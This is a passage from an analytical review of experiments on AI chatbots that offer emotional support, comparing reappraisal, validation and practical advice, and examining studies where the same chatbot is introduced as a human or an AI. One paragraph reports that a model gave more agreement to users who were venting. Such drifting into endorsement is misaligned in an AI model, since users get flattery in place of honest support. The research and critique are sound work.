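The recipients didn't know who had written the replies. The instructions said only that they had reached out for support and received a response, so they weren't giving an opinion of AI when they rated the messages. The ratings therefore don't support Bergner and colleagues' suggestion that people may be starting to see AI as less cold.

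The professionals' scores also probably underestimate what professionals can do. Each answered three abusive comments in a text box, without knowing anything about the person they were writing to. One offered to "process together" how the comment had made the recipient feel, which is a reasonable way to start a conversation but a weak message on its own.

### Before and after, without a comparison group

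Two further projects studied people during a supportive interaction but didn't compare it with any other activity. In two field studies, van Minkelen and Konijn gave participants a stressful task and then had a humanoid robot comfort them without a hidden operator. The researchers compared four versions of the robot, which differed in how human it seemed and what kinds of interaction its design allowed. Perceived stress fell with every version, but heart rate did not.

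Van Minkelen and Konijn suggest that the robot may have helped people see the situation differently. That would fit the earlier finding that reappraisal can change feelings without changing bodily responses. But people also tend to feel less stressed once a stressful task is over. Because all four versions involved a robot, comparing them cannot show whether people felt better because the robot comforted them or because time had passed. Participants may also have guessed that the robot was supposed to help. The heart-rate result is also unclear, because meeting a humanoid robot is exciting, and excitement could keep the heart beating fast while a person starts to feel better.

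Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, collected much more data from far fewer people. They built PAIR, a companion based on Claude Opus 4.8 that asks about an event, acknowledges the feeling and then suggests something to do or another way to look at the event. Nineteen adults aged 18 to 33, none in psychological or psychiatric treatment, used it for 14 days. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each, and the median session lasted under three minutes. Before and after each session, they rated their valence and arousal on the self-assessment manikin's nine-point scales.

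The researchers sorted the sessions by how participants felt at the start.

| Starting state | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious (unpleasant, activated) | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected (unpleasant, low activation) | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited (pleasant, activated) | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm (pleasant, low activation) | +0.30 | +0.91 |
| All sessions | +0.53 | +0.33 |

These figures show the change between mood ratings made minutes apart on the same scales. The overall gain in valence was small partly because many sessions began when people already felt good. Valence rose by 1.34 points in the 29% of sessions that began at 4 or lower, but fell by 0.11 in the 38% that began at 7 or higher, where there was little room to improve.

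Regression to the mean would produce much of the same pattern, with low scores rising and high ones falling. Excited sessions fit this explanation even though they started high in arousal and did not fall, because arousal rose by an average of 0.33 points across all sessions. The change was below that average in the anxious and excited sessions and above it in the dejected and calm ones. Participants also described the event before giving their first rating, which may have stirred up feelings that would then have faded during any three-minute conversation.

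Some evidence suggests that the conversation itself affected mood. In 4% of sessions, participants wrote a correction because they felt that PAIR had misunderstood them. Among the 12 people who had sessions both with and without corrections, valence started at similar levels in both, but on average it fell by 0.27 points in sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in the others. Time alone should have improved mood in both. However, people whose mood gets worse during a conversation may also judge their partner more harshly, so the drop in mood could have led to the corrections.

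The sample is probably biased towards PAIR as well. Five of the 24 people who signed up withdrew, and they may have been the ones who liked it least. Those who stayed earned up to $80, depending partly on how many days they completed.

Quan and colleagues did not measure how long each improvement lasted. The closest they came was asking participants on some evenings whether they had tried an earlier suggestion. Of 44 usable answers, 24 described trying it with a good result, such as losing a headache after a break from the screen, and eight said they had not tried it. Some suggestions were impractical. For example, one participant couldn't get the matcha that PAIR recommended because it was five in the morning.

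### Valence and arousal

There is fairly good evidence that valence improves immediately, since the improvement appears with a scripted chatbot, with single messages from language models and with a companion that people used every day. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The only effect size from a comparison with a neutral task is Rose's 0.37, from a program that chose from prewritten lines. PAIR uses a far more capable model, but its gains of 1.2 to 1.9 points in unhappy sessions include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

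Arousal is harder to judge because none of the controlled experiments measured it separately, but Hu and colleagues' results allow a rough inference. Let v and a be the chatbot's effects on valence and arousal, compared with the journal. In the geometry that LaRowe and colleagues describe, angry or fearful feelings change by (a − v)/√2, and by the same reasoning, sad and flat feelings change by −(a + v)/√2. If the chatbot raised valence by one point and left arousal alone, both kinds of feeling would fall by 0.7. If it also lowered arousal by one point, anger and fear would fall by 1.4 and sadness would not change. The second pattern is closer to what the students reported, which suggests that the chatbot left them calmer than the journal did. The inference fails if the students were not sad to begin with.

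Calming people is not always the right aim, however. In PAIR's dejected sessions, people felt better and more activated, which may be what relief feels like for someone who has been inactive.

Reading transcripts can't replace asking people how they feel. PAIR's model estimated each user's feelings after the conversation, and its estimates correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.61 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. On average, it rated arousal 1.1 points lower than users did. Text leaves out tone of voice, and PAIR discarded it even when users spoke aloud. Before giving advice, PAIR could also overestimate arousal, as one participant's correction shows: "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

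## Which kind of message helps most: reappraisal, practical change or validation?

No kind of message has proved best. Reappraisal has the most research behind it, and adding validation seems to make it work slightly better, at least for anger. Practical suggestions look promising, but researchers have hardly tested them on their own in chatbots. Most experiments compare two versions of reappraisal, or a person's reappraisal with a machine's, so they can't show whether another kind of message would have helped more.

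### GPT-4 against trained people

Reappraisal is easy to test because researchers can give people and a model the same bad situation and compare what they write. *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, by Li, Herderich and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with people trained in reappraisal in four studies with 3,740 participants.

In the vignette study, people and GPT-4 responded to short descriptions of upsetting events. Sidik (2026), in *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences*, gives the example of someone who feels unwanted because a friend forgot a promised birthday dinner. One reappraisal is that the friend probably had a busy week, and that her offer shows she cares. According to *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary of the project, independent raters found GPT-4's reappraisals more effective, novel and empathic than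 the human ones. Sidik reports that GPT-4 did better than 80% of the human reappraisals.

Those raters were not in the situations they read about. In another study, participants described upsetting events of their own, received a reappraisal in real time from a human or GPT-4, and rated it. GPT-4's reappraisals again received higher ratings. This is better evidence, but it still measures how people rated the messages rather than their mood.

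To test whether the human writers did worse than GPT-4 because they weren't trying very hard, the researchers offered people money for better reappraisals. These people spent longer on the task, but the gap between them and GPT-4 did not close. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, refers to this result.

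It is less clear what makes GPT-4 skilled at reappraisal. Reappraisals that stayed close to the details of the situation got better ratings, but GPT-4's were no closer than the human ones. GPT-4 used more complex language, such as "perhaps" where people wrote "maybe", but complexity predicted ratings only weakly. Amit Goldenberg, a psychologist on the project, suggested to Sidik that people take sophisticated language as a sign that a supporter is reliable.

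In the remaining study, the researchers told participants when a reappraisal came from AI. This lowered ratings of its effectiveness, but participants still rated GPT-4's reappraisals above the human ones. This suggests that people care who wrote a reappraisal, but not enough to prefer the human versions. Goldenberg's conclusion that people are really after human understanding goes further than the result supports.

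### Adding validation to reappraisal

Li and Shih tested whether validation improves reappraisal by AI. Their 1,208 participants, all employed full-time in the United States, each wrote at least 80 words about a recent incident at work that had made them angry. They then exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o and could continue as long as they liked.

In the plain version, GPT-4o was told only to reappraise, for example by suggesting that a rude colleague might have personal problems. In the validating version, it also had to identify the user's emotion, acknowledge it and express the same feeling. Each version appeared under both an AI label and a human label.

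| Group | Fall in anger | Fall in negative affect | Rated success in regulating anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label, plain | 0.92 | 0.31 | 3.44 |
| AI label, validating | 1.18 | 0.39 | 3.82 |
| Human label, plain | 1.24 | 0.48 | 4.03 |
| Human label, validating | 1.49 | 0.60 | 4.30 |

Anger, negative affect and rated success were all measured on scales from 1 to 7. When the messages were labelled as coming from an AI, validation reduced anger by an extra 0.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.49). This effect is small (d of about 0.2), and the effect on rated success was about the same size. The difference in negative affect could easily be due to chance. Across all four groups, average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10, so many people were still fairly angry afterwards.

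Validation seems to help modestly whether the partner is labelled AI or human, but it doesn't seem to reduce the effect of the label. It added 0.25 points to the reduction in anger under the human label and about as much under the AI label, so the difference between the labels was 0.32 points without validation and 0.31 with it. Li and Shih conclude that validation narrows the gap between AI and human support, but this is true only when the AI validates and the "human" doesn't. In that comparison, the AI reduced anger nearly as much as the "human" did.

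The validating version also did more than tell people that their feelings made sense. Its prompt included sample lines such as "I feel concerned too" and asked it to use exclamation marks and match the intensity of the user's feelings, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of acknowledging anger from the benefit of claiming to share it. Only 62% of people in the validating groups described their partner as validating rather than neutral, so not everyone noticed the difference.

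Li and Shih also looked at why validation helped. In separate analyses, feeling supported accounted statistically for 66% of validation's effect on anger when the partner was labelled an AI, and seeing the partner as empathetic accounted for 57%. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added. Participants rated their partner after the conversation, so people who had calmed down for some other reason may have rated it more generously.

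By contrast, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, from the University of Manchester team, found that adding or removing a simple acknowledgement, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", made no difference to how helpful people found the messages. The test had 196 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, it would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about d = 0.4 or larger, twice the size of the one Li and Shih found. One sentence of acknowledgement is also a much weaker treatment than five rounds of shared indignation. The two results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from validation.

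Even a small benefit may be worth having, provided validation doesn't turn into agreement. Chi and colleagues' analysis suggests that a chatbot can soothe users without endorsing their account, since the two were almost unrelated across 8,930 replies (a correlation of 0.04). However, GPT-5.6 did more of both when people were venting than when they were asking for advice. Someone who vents about a problem they could fix may therefore get extra agreement along with extra comfort.

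### Comfort or a new perspective?

Li and Shih added validation to reappraisal, so their experiment doesn't show how validation would do alone. An older experiment came closer to comparing validation with reappraisal. Lisanne Pauw and colleagues asked 115 people in Los Angeles to recall something that had angered or worried them and discuss it with Julie, a virtual human on a screen (reported in Manis, 2022, *Talking with a virtual human might help to reduce negative emotions*). Julie offered either emotional support, meaning comfort and closeness, or cognitive support, meaning help to think differently about the event. The researchers led participants to believe that Julie was autonomous, but an experimenter controlled it.

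Distress fell by similar amounts after both kinds of support, for both anger and worry. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Li and Shih found. It also had no control group, so talking about the event may have been enough to help.

People often resist cognitive support from a friend, meaning attempts to change how they see a problem, even though psychologists consider it necessary for long-term recovery. Pauw and colleagues suggest that people may resist it less from a virtual human. Of those who had received cognitive support, 43% said they wanted to keep talking to Julie, compared with 35% of those who had received emotional support. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that cognitive support made people less willing to continue.

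A language model can now run such a conversation without a hidden operator. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had 100 employees of a large American technology company discuss a stressful situation at work with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The users had to reinterpret the situation themselves, guided by 11 questions from the chatbot. The questions started with what had happened and which thought was most troubling, and ended with how the situation might be an opportunity.

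Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but this study had no comparison group either. Users' messages also became less negative, according to software that analysed the conversations. This is weak evidence, because people will sound more cheerful when asked about opportunities than when asked what troubles them most.

Users disagreed about validation. Several liked having the chatbot affirm their feelings or the efforts they had already made. One was reassured to hear that they had not overlooked anything, while another complained of "lots of validation" and wanted to be challenged more.

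*A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (Laban, Wang and Gunes, 2025) tested reappraisal over a longer period. Twenty-one university students each had five conversations in two weeks with a child-like robot that used GPT-3.5. In each session, the robot asked two positive questions about a topic such as relationships or accomplishments, and then one about a difficulty. It used the student's earlier answers to suggest a more positive view of the difficulty.

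The average mood score rose from 4.72 before sessions to 5.35 afterwards. By the end, students also reported a stronger tendency to reappraise and to accept what had happened, but no less rumination or self-blame. There was again no comparison group, and each session began with two rounds of questions about good things in the student's life, which could improve mood without any reappraisal.

### Practical change

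Few chatbot experiments isolate the effect of situation modification (practical change). The best direct comparison comes from Nozaki and Mikolajczak's studies of messages written by people. In the first, 360 Japanese adults wrote letters to fictional pen pals. In the second, 116 students spent three weeks posting about their troubles on a forum and replying to one another. They rated how much each of the 1,823 replies had relieved their negative emotions.

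The researchers counted how many sentences in each message used each strategy. The table shows how much one more sentence of each kind raised the rating, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Strategy | Letters, rated by assistants | Forum replies, rated by recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic responding, which includes validation | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Problem-solving | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Reappraisal | 0.10 | 0.10 |

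Empathic responding ranked first in both studies, though only narrowly on the forum. The forum result for problem-solving was uncertain, with an interval from slightly below zero to 0.16. Helpers also chose what to write, so advice and sympathy may have come from different kinds of helpers or answered different kinds of posts.

On the forum, problem-solving and reappraisal each added 0.18 points per sentence when the poster's emotions were relatively mild, but neither had a clear effect when they were relatively intense. Nozaki and Mikolajczak had predicted this for reappraisal, because it takes mental effort for a very upset person to follow someone else's new interpretation. They reported no similar pattern for empathic responding. It might therefore be better for a chatbot to acknowledge a strong feeling before offering suggestions, but nobody on the forum was randomly assigned to get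 help in that order.

The Manchester research offers the best experimental evidence for concrete suggestions. A test with 188 participants identified "actionable support", meaning specific steps people could use, as a key reason for the language models' advantage over human writers. Such steps improved emotional outcomes whether the message came from a person or an AI. But besides practical next steps, the category includes breathing techniques, which don't change the situation, and step-by-step reframing, which is a detailed form of reappraisal. The finding therefore supports being specific, which a chatbot can do with any strategy.

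Practical suggestions are also at a disadvantage in almost every experiment because researchers measure mood within minutes. Reappraisal and validation can work as soon as someone reads them. Advice to ask a colleague to swap shifts may bring some hope straight away, but most of its benefit depends on the colleague agreeing. It may raise anxiety at first, since the person has an awkward message to send. To test practical suggestions fairly, researchers would have to follow people until they had had a chance to act, then ask them whether the problem was still there.

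Conversations can also mix strategies. Some of the employees in the stress study went from rethinking a problem to planning what to do about it. One was nervous about presenting to a large group of customers in a second language and losing their attention. By the end, they planned to use automatic captions and pause for questions. Another said the conversation had helped them organise their approach but reported no change in stress, so the conversation would count as a failure if judged by a mood score.

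### Does it matter whether the problem can be changed?

Some emotion researchers argue that the right strategy depends on how much control a person has over the situation. If they can't change it, reinterpreting it is the only way to feel better. If they can, distress may be useful because it motivates them to act, and a soothing reinterpretation could remove that motivation.

The main evidence that reappraisal can be harmful comes from Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*. They measured 170 people's ability to reappraise, their recent stress and their depression. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if it was controllable. This is a correlation, and people who can reappraise well don't necessarily do it at the wrong time.

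In *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, Haines, Gleeson and colleagues looked at when people used reappraisal. About ten times a day for a week, 74 young adults reported on their phones how much they had used reappraisal and how much control they had over events. Using more reappraisal overall was not associated with better well-being. But people who used it more when they had less control reported less depression, anxiety and stress than people who used it more when they had more control.

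A preregistered replication by Willroth and colleagues, *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of “The Wisdom to Know the Difference”* (2025), did not reproduce that result. It found no evidence that matching reappraisal to how much control people had over a situation was linked to well-being. FORRT's *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, a record of attempts to replicate the original study, lists the 2025 attempt as failed and adds that the link was still absent after the researchers accounted for key confounders and moderators.

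The failed replication weakens the claim that reappraising controllable problems is a bad habit. But the study concerned people's own habits and general well-being, not the effect of particular messages, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot should write to someone with a fixable problem. Ford and Troy (2019) point out that a strategy can fail because it doesn't make the person feel better or because it doesn't help them achieve their goal. A reappraisal that improves mood as intended can still fail in the second way.

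One of Nozaki and Mikolajczak's two unhappy pen pals had lost her dog, and the other had lost her job and had a child to support. If the controllability argument is right, reappraisal should help more with the loss of the dog, and problem-solving should help more with the layoff. Nothing can bring back the dog, so there is almost no problem to solve, and a message about the dog's good life carries little risk of discouraging useful action. The layoff may be final, but the woman can look for work, claim benefits and ask former colleagues about vacancies.

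The researchers found no strong evidence that the benefit of problem-solving or reappraisal depended on which pen pal received the letter. Only the benefit of empathic responding clearly differed, with each sentence of it adding 0.34 points in letters about the dog's death and 0.20 in letters about the layoff. Sympathy helped in both cases, but it seems to matter most when there is nothing to fix.

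Reappraising the layoff could also encourage or discourage action, depending on what the message reinterprets. "Losing this job might be a chance to rest" could make looking for work seem less urgent, which is a problem if the rent is due. "The company was cutting costs, so the layoff doesn't reflect how good you are" doesn't reduce the urgency and might give her the confidence to apply elsewhere. Both are reappraisals of the same controllable problem, so controllability alone doesn't distinguish between them.

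The letters are only a partial test of the argument, because the feared harm would come later, if someone felt better and put off acting. To detect it, researchers would have to send different messages to people who had actually lost their jobs and count their job applications over the next few weeks.

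## What happens when the same chatbot is introduced as a human?

People usually rate a chatbot more highly when they think it is a person, but this belief doesn't reliably make them feel better afterwards. Some studies found that chatting relieved distress a little more when the chatbot was introduced as a human, others found no difference, and one project with very short exchanges found that it relieved distress less. Many of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect, and participants often doubted what the researchers told them about their partner.

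### A chatbot that did worse than no support

The most striking result in favour of the human label comes from the Amsterdam group, whose chatbot sorted problems by keyword and filled in templates. In *Can a Chatbot Comfort Humans?*, Medeiros, Bosse and Gerritsen assigned people to one of three groups for three days. Two groups got support from the chatbot, but one knew it came from a computer and the other believed a human was writing it. The third group got no support. Participants rated their stress before and after each interaction.

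The "human" group had the best results and the "computer" group had the worst, behind even the people who got no support. The researchers concluded that who people think sent a supportive message might matter more than its content.

The "computer" group's rank below the unsupported group is weak evidence that a labelled chatbot does harm. The abstract only ranks the three groups, and doesn't establish that the gap between the bottom two was larger than chance would produce. If neither the support nor the label had any effect, this exact order would still come up one time in six. If the difference is real, honest labelling turned a helpful program into a harmful one, which would be a serious problem for any service that tells its users they are talking to a chatbot.

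The design also doesn't fully support the conclusion about content. Both groups that received support used the same chatbot, so the researchers varied the supposed sender but not the quality of the messages. To compare the effects of sender and quality, they would have needed better and worse messages under each label. Templates may also be a special case, because people might forgive clumsy wording from someone who seems to be making an effort.

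### Studies that found equal benefits

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) used the opposite deception. All 98 participants chatted with a person, but the researchers told some of them it was a chatbot. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that they used people because chatbots were not yet good enough at responding to emotional problems.

Some participants talked about their feelings and others about their schedule for the day. Those who talked about their feelings felt better and more optimistic afterwards. They also felt more understood and warmer towards their partner. The researchers found the same benefits whether the partner was introduced as a chatbot or as a human.

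The schedule conversations are a good control, but the experiment was small for the claim that both labels bring equal benefits. Testing that claim requires measuring the benefit under each label and comparing the two. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between the benefits only if it was larger than a full standard deviation. If the human label had doubled a medium-sized benefit, they would probably have missed it.

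The people who were told they had a chatbot would also have found it remarkably good for its time. Some may have been impressed and others may have guessed the truth, and either reaction would have made the results for the two labels more similar. Ho acknowledges that the result assumes a chatbot that responds as well as a person. She adds that the team later found important differences between chatbot and human partners in some kinds of conversation.

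In a newer experiment, Hu had 279 people vent to an AI, and some of them believed that a human was replying. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived social support rose by similar amounts in both groups. However, the researchers slightly edited the supposed human's replies to make them more believable. Those edits may have made the replies a little better or worse, which could hide a small effect of believing the partner was human.

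The preprint's title refers to venting to "a Human", while the published version by Hu and four co-authors has "a Perceived Human". The published title is more accurate because an AI generated the replies in both groups. Hu's conference abstract still suggests that chatbots may improve well-being as much as human responders do, which an experiment without human responders can't show.

In two preregistered studies with 801 participants, reported in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn varied both whether people believed their partner was a chatbot or a human and how supportively the partner responded to their good news. The Amsterdam experiment lacked this comparison. How participants felt afterwards depended on how the partner responded, but not on whether they thought it was human. This counts against the Amsterdam group's conclusion, though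 people sharing good news may care less about who is listening than people in distress do.

### How small an effect could these studies detect?

A failure to find a difference is only informative if the study could have found one. When researchers compare two equal groups, they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

d = 5.6/√N

where N is the total number of participants. This assumes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For Hu's 279 participants, the formula gives 0.34. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

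Li and Shih's experiment with 1,208 angry employees could reliably detect an effect as small as about d = 0.16. Anger fell about 0.3 points more when the chatbot was labeled human (d of roughly 0.25). If the label's true effect on stress were the same size, Hu's study would have had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

The experiments that found no difference don't contradict Li and Shih. Together they make a large advantage for the human label unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible. The label may also affect anger and stress differently.

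### The Hong Kong experiment

*Attitudes towards AI counseling*, by Keung and So, measured both stress and the quality of support, so we can compare how introducing the chatbot as a human affected each. Keung and So were responding to a shortage of mental-health staff in Hong Kong, where the wait for psychiatric services can exceed 100 weeks in some areas. Participants had no psychiatric diagnosis and had never received online counselling. Each chose a problem and discussed it in Cantonese for 50 minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. A coin flip decided whether the researchers told them they would be talking to a human or an AI.

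Of the 161 people recruited, 110 remained in the analysis, 55 in each group. Most of the others had dropped out or chatted for less than 40 minutes.

| Average on a ten-point scale | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of support | 7.12 | 6.34 |
| Stress before | 6.42 | 6.45 |
| Stress after | 5.75 | 5.91 |
| Fall in stress | 0.67 | 0.54 |

People who thought they had a human counsellor rated the support 0.78 points higher, a medium-sized effect. The "Hedges' correction of 1.55" in the abstract is the spread of scores used to standardise this difference, not the effect size. Dividing 0.78 by 1.55 gives an effect size of 0.50. The test statistic, t = 2.64, gives the same result: 2.64 × √(1/55 + 1/55) = 0.50.

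The support rating combined five questions. The label made the most difference to answers about whether the counsellor had worked on what the participant wanted to talk about (7.64 versus 6.58), even though this question is more about what happened in the conversation than how warm the counsellor seemed.

The chatbot's speed may have contributed to the gap. To make it seem human, the researchers slowed it for both groups to the pace of a person reading and typing, at 57 characters a minute. A 100-character reply would therefore take nearly two minutes, which is normal for a counsellor but oddly slow for a chatbot. Some people in the AI group may have rated it lower because of that.

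Stress fell significantly in both groups, and the falls differed by only 0.13 points. The experiment was too small to establish that the label affects opinions but not mood. The paper tests each group's fall separately, but its test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.9 points for the difference between the two falls. At the upper end, the extra relief from the human label would be larger than the entire fall measured in either group.

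It is also unclear how much of the fall in stress was due to the chatbot, because participants first rated it before the session was scheduled and could complete the final survey up to 12 hours afterward.

The researchers then told the "human" group the truth and asked the same questions again. The group's average rating of the support dropped from 7.12 to 6.61, which was not significantly different from the AI group's 6.34. Their stress hardly changed (5.75 to 5.64).

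This is more persuasive than the comparison between groups, because the same people judged the same conversation twice. Learning that their counsellor was an AI lowered their opinion of the support but did not bring the stress back. However, they had also just learned that the researchers had deceived them, so some may have lowered their ratings out of annoyance. Others may have done so because being asked again suggested that the researchers expected a different answer.

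### A label can change the conversation

A user who thinks the partner is a machine may write less, which gives the chatbot less to respond to. In a live chat, the effect of the label therefore includes any change in the chatbot's replies as well as the change in how people receive them.

Researchers can separate the effect of the partner's words from the effect of the label by preparing the partner's side in advance. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used an exercise in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Participants thought the exchange was live, but they were reading answers that students or a language model had written earlier. The researchers prompted the model, Google's PaLM 2, to invent six typical students and answer as each of them.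 In the part that varied the label, 334 people read human or AI answers labelled as human or AI.

When the partner was labelled human, the model's answers created more closeness than the students' answers, which the researchers attribute to the model revealing more about its characters. The AI label reduced closeness, though people still came to feel closer to the partner. It also led people to write shorter answers. The partner's answers could not change in response, but in a live conversation, participants' shorter answers might have led to less specific replies and reduced closeness further.

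Feeling close to a partner is not the same as feeling less distressed. The exercise may also put a chatbot labelled as an AI at an unusual disadvantage, because it depends on both partners sharing personal experiences, and an AI has to make them up.

In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (Meng and Dai, 2021), 278 students discussed something stressful. Emotional support reduced their stress and worry by making the partner seem more supportive. But a chatbot that talked about itself without offering support did worse than one that didn't respond to the student's problem at all. These results suggest that personal stories, which a designer might add to make a chatbot seem more human, can't replace support.

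Ho and colleagues' participants disclosed as much to a supposed chatbot as to a person. *Digital confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, also found no difference in how intimate participants considered their disclosures to a human or a chatbot. Its participants were less afraid of being judged by the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these two reactions might have cancelled each other out.

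Another experiment found that people wrote more to a chatbot when it was introduced as a human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults talked to two identical scripted chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Each participant talked to both in random order.

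Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, found that conversation more comforting, and thought Sam was more capable of feeling and acting. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and their answers to it contained more emotional language, both positive and negative, despite being shorter. They did not trust either one significantly more.

The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's mood improved. Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, which is awkward for a study of deception.

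### An advantage for the AI label

The clearest evidence against the human label comes from *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026). In its first study, 600 employed American adults imagined arriving late for work at a university bookstore because of a traffic jam. They listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, then wrote about the incident to either a coworker or an AI system. After a short wait, everyone heard the same recorded message of support.

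Participants then rated their feelings from 1 to 5. Those who believed the support came from an AI reported less distress on all three measures.

| After the same message | Told "coworker" | Told "AI" | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 3.39 | 2.97 | 0.37 |
| Anxiety | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.57 |
| Negative affect | 3.06 | 2.80 | 0.28 |

People may have felt more distress with the coworker because discussing a shared boss with a coworker is risky. A second study with 1,099 people therefore added a stranger from a support hotline. The AI group again reported the least distress, with average stress of 2.95 compared with 3.25 in both human groups. This suggests that familiarity with the helper doesn't explain the result.

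The samples are large and the results consistent, so chance probably doesn't explain them. The findings conflict with Li and Shih's experiment, in which negative affect fell more when the partner was labeled human. Both projects concerned bad treatment at work and kept the supportive partner the same while changing its label.

The designs differ in other ways that might matter. Li and Shih's participants described a real experience and had at least five rounds of conversation with a supposed expert. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants sent one message about an imaginary incident and received one reply. They did this in 2021, before most people had used a fluent chatbot. Their answers may partly reflect how they expected a coworker or a machine to make them feel.

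In Raveendhran and Foulk's more realistic third study, another 448 people described a bad encounter of their own, such as being cut off in traffic or arguing with a neighbour, and received support in real time from a person or an AI. Those supported by the AI again reported better well-being and less worry that their partner would think badly of them. But this time the AI and the human helpers each wrote their own replies. The AI may simply have written better messages, so we can't conclude from this study that people's beliefs about their partner made the difference.

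### Comparing the results

The table shows the experiments most directly relevant to distress or to how people rate a supportive partner. A dash means there is no result to compare for that outcome.

| Study | Design | How researchers created or checked belief | Mood | Rating of the partner or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can a Chatbot Comfort Humans?* | Template chatbot for three days, with a no-support group | Presented the support as computer-generated or human | Best with the human label, worst with the AI label | — |
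| Ho and colleagues | 98 people; a person wrote all replies | Presented some of the human partners as chatbots | Similar benefit | Equally understanding |
| Meng and Dai | 278 students discussed a stressor | Presented the partner as a chatbot or a human | Support reduced stress and worry | Perceived supportiveness helped to explain the benefit |
| Keung and So | 110 people; one 50-minute chat with GPT-4 | Slowed the replies; excluded people who answered "definitely an AI" | Similar falls in stress, imprecisely measured | Higher with the human label (d about 0.5) |
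| Hu | 279 people vented to an AI | Edited the "human" replies to make them believable | Similar falls in stress and loneliness | Similar rise in perceived social support |
| Dolan, on "Sam" and "D12" | 22 people talked to both | Most suspected that both were chatbots | — | "Sam" more comforting, "D12" friendlier |
| Li and Shih | 1,208 angry employees talked to GPT-4o | Fake profile and typos; excluded 87 people who didn't believe in the human | Anger fell about 0.3 points more with the human label | Higher success ratings with the human label |
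| Raveendhran and Foulk, first two studies | 1,699 people; one message and one recorded reply | Described the sender in a simulation | Less distress with the AI label | — |

The results for ratings are more consistent than those for mood, at least where a language model wrote the replies. In Hong Kong, the human label had a medium-sized effect on ratings, about twice as large as the effect on anger that Li and Shih found. This isn't surprising, because the label describes the partner people are rating, while their mood also depends on the problem they came with, which is the same whoever replies.

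Li and Shih provide the best single estimate of the effect on mood in real conversations about real problems. It suggests that introducing the chatbot as a human helps slightly more, at least with anger. Raveendhran and Foulk's results are a good reason not to assume the same for every kind of distress or exchange.

### When participants don't believe the label

Guy Laban, one of the researchers on the "Sam" experiment, told Dolan that "almost everyone knew they were still talking to a chatbot". Laban concludes that introducing the chatbot as a human changed people's behaviour, whether or not they believed it.

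That is possible, since people often respond to social cues out of habit. But with two similar chatbots to compare, participants might also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and tried to cooperate. The names may also have mattered, since "Sam" sounds friendlier than "Chatbot D12". A third partner called "Chatbot Sam" would have helped separate the effect of the name from the effect of the claim to be human. In any case, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of actually believing that the partner is a person. Dolan's article nevertheless opens with the claim that people share more when they believe they are interacting with a human.

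Other researchers report far fewer doubters, but their counts depend on how they measured doubt. Kleinert and colleagues recruited 359 people for their first study and excluded only six for doubting that the exchange was live. Keung and So asked participants to rate their chat partner on a four-point scale from "definitely an AI" to "definitely a human". They excluded only the two people who chose "definitely an AI", so others with strong suspicions could have remained in the "human" group. But a stricter threshold might exclude some people who believed the label during the conversation, because a direct question can create doubt afterward.

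Keeping doubters in the analysis makes the effect of belief look smaller. If people who see through the human label react as though they had seen an AI label, then

observed effect = true effect × share of people who believe the label

If believing that the partner is human has a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but only half of the "human" group believes it, the observed effect will be 0.2. Researchers then need four times as many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about 16/d² people, which is 100 for an effect of 0.4 and 400 for an effect of 0.2.

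Excluding doubters causes a different problem, because the quality of the conversation may affect whether people believe the label. In an invented example, the label has no effect on mood. Of 100 people told that their partner is human, 50 have a good conversation and their stress falls by two points. The other 50 have a dull one and their stress falls by one point, so the average fall is 1.5. Twenty people from the dull conversations doubt that their partner is human, and the researchers exclude them, which raises the average fall to about 1.63. The AI group has the same mix of conversations, but nobody is excluded from it, so its average stays at 1.5 and the human label appears to help when it doesn't.

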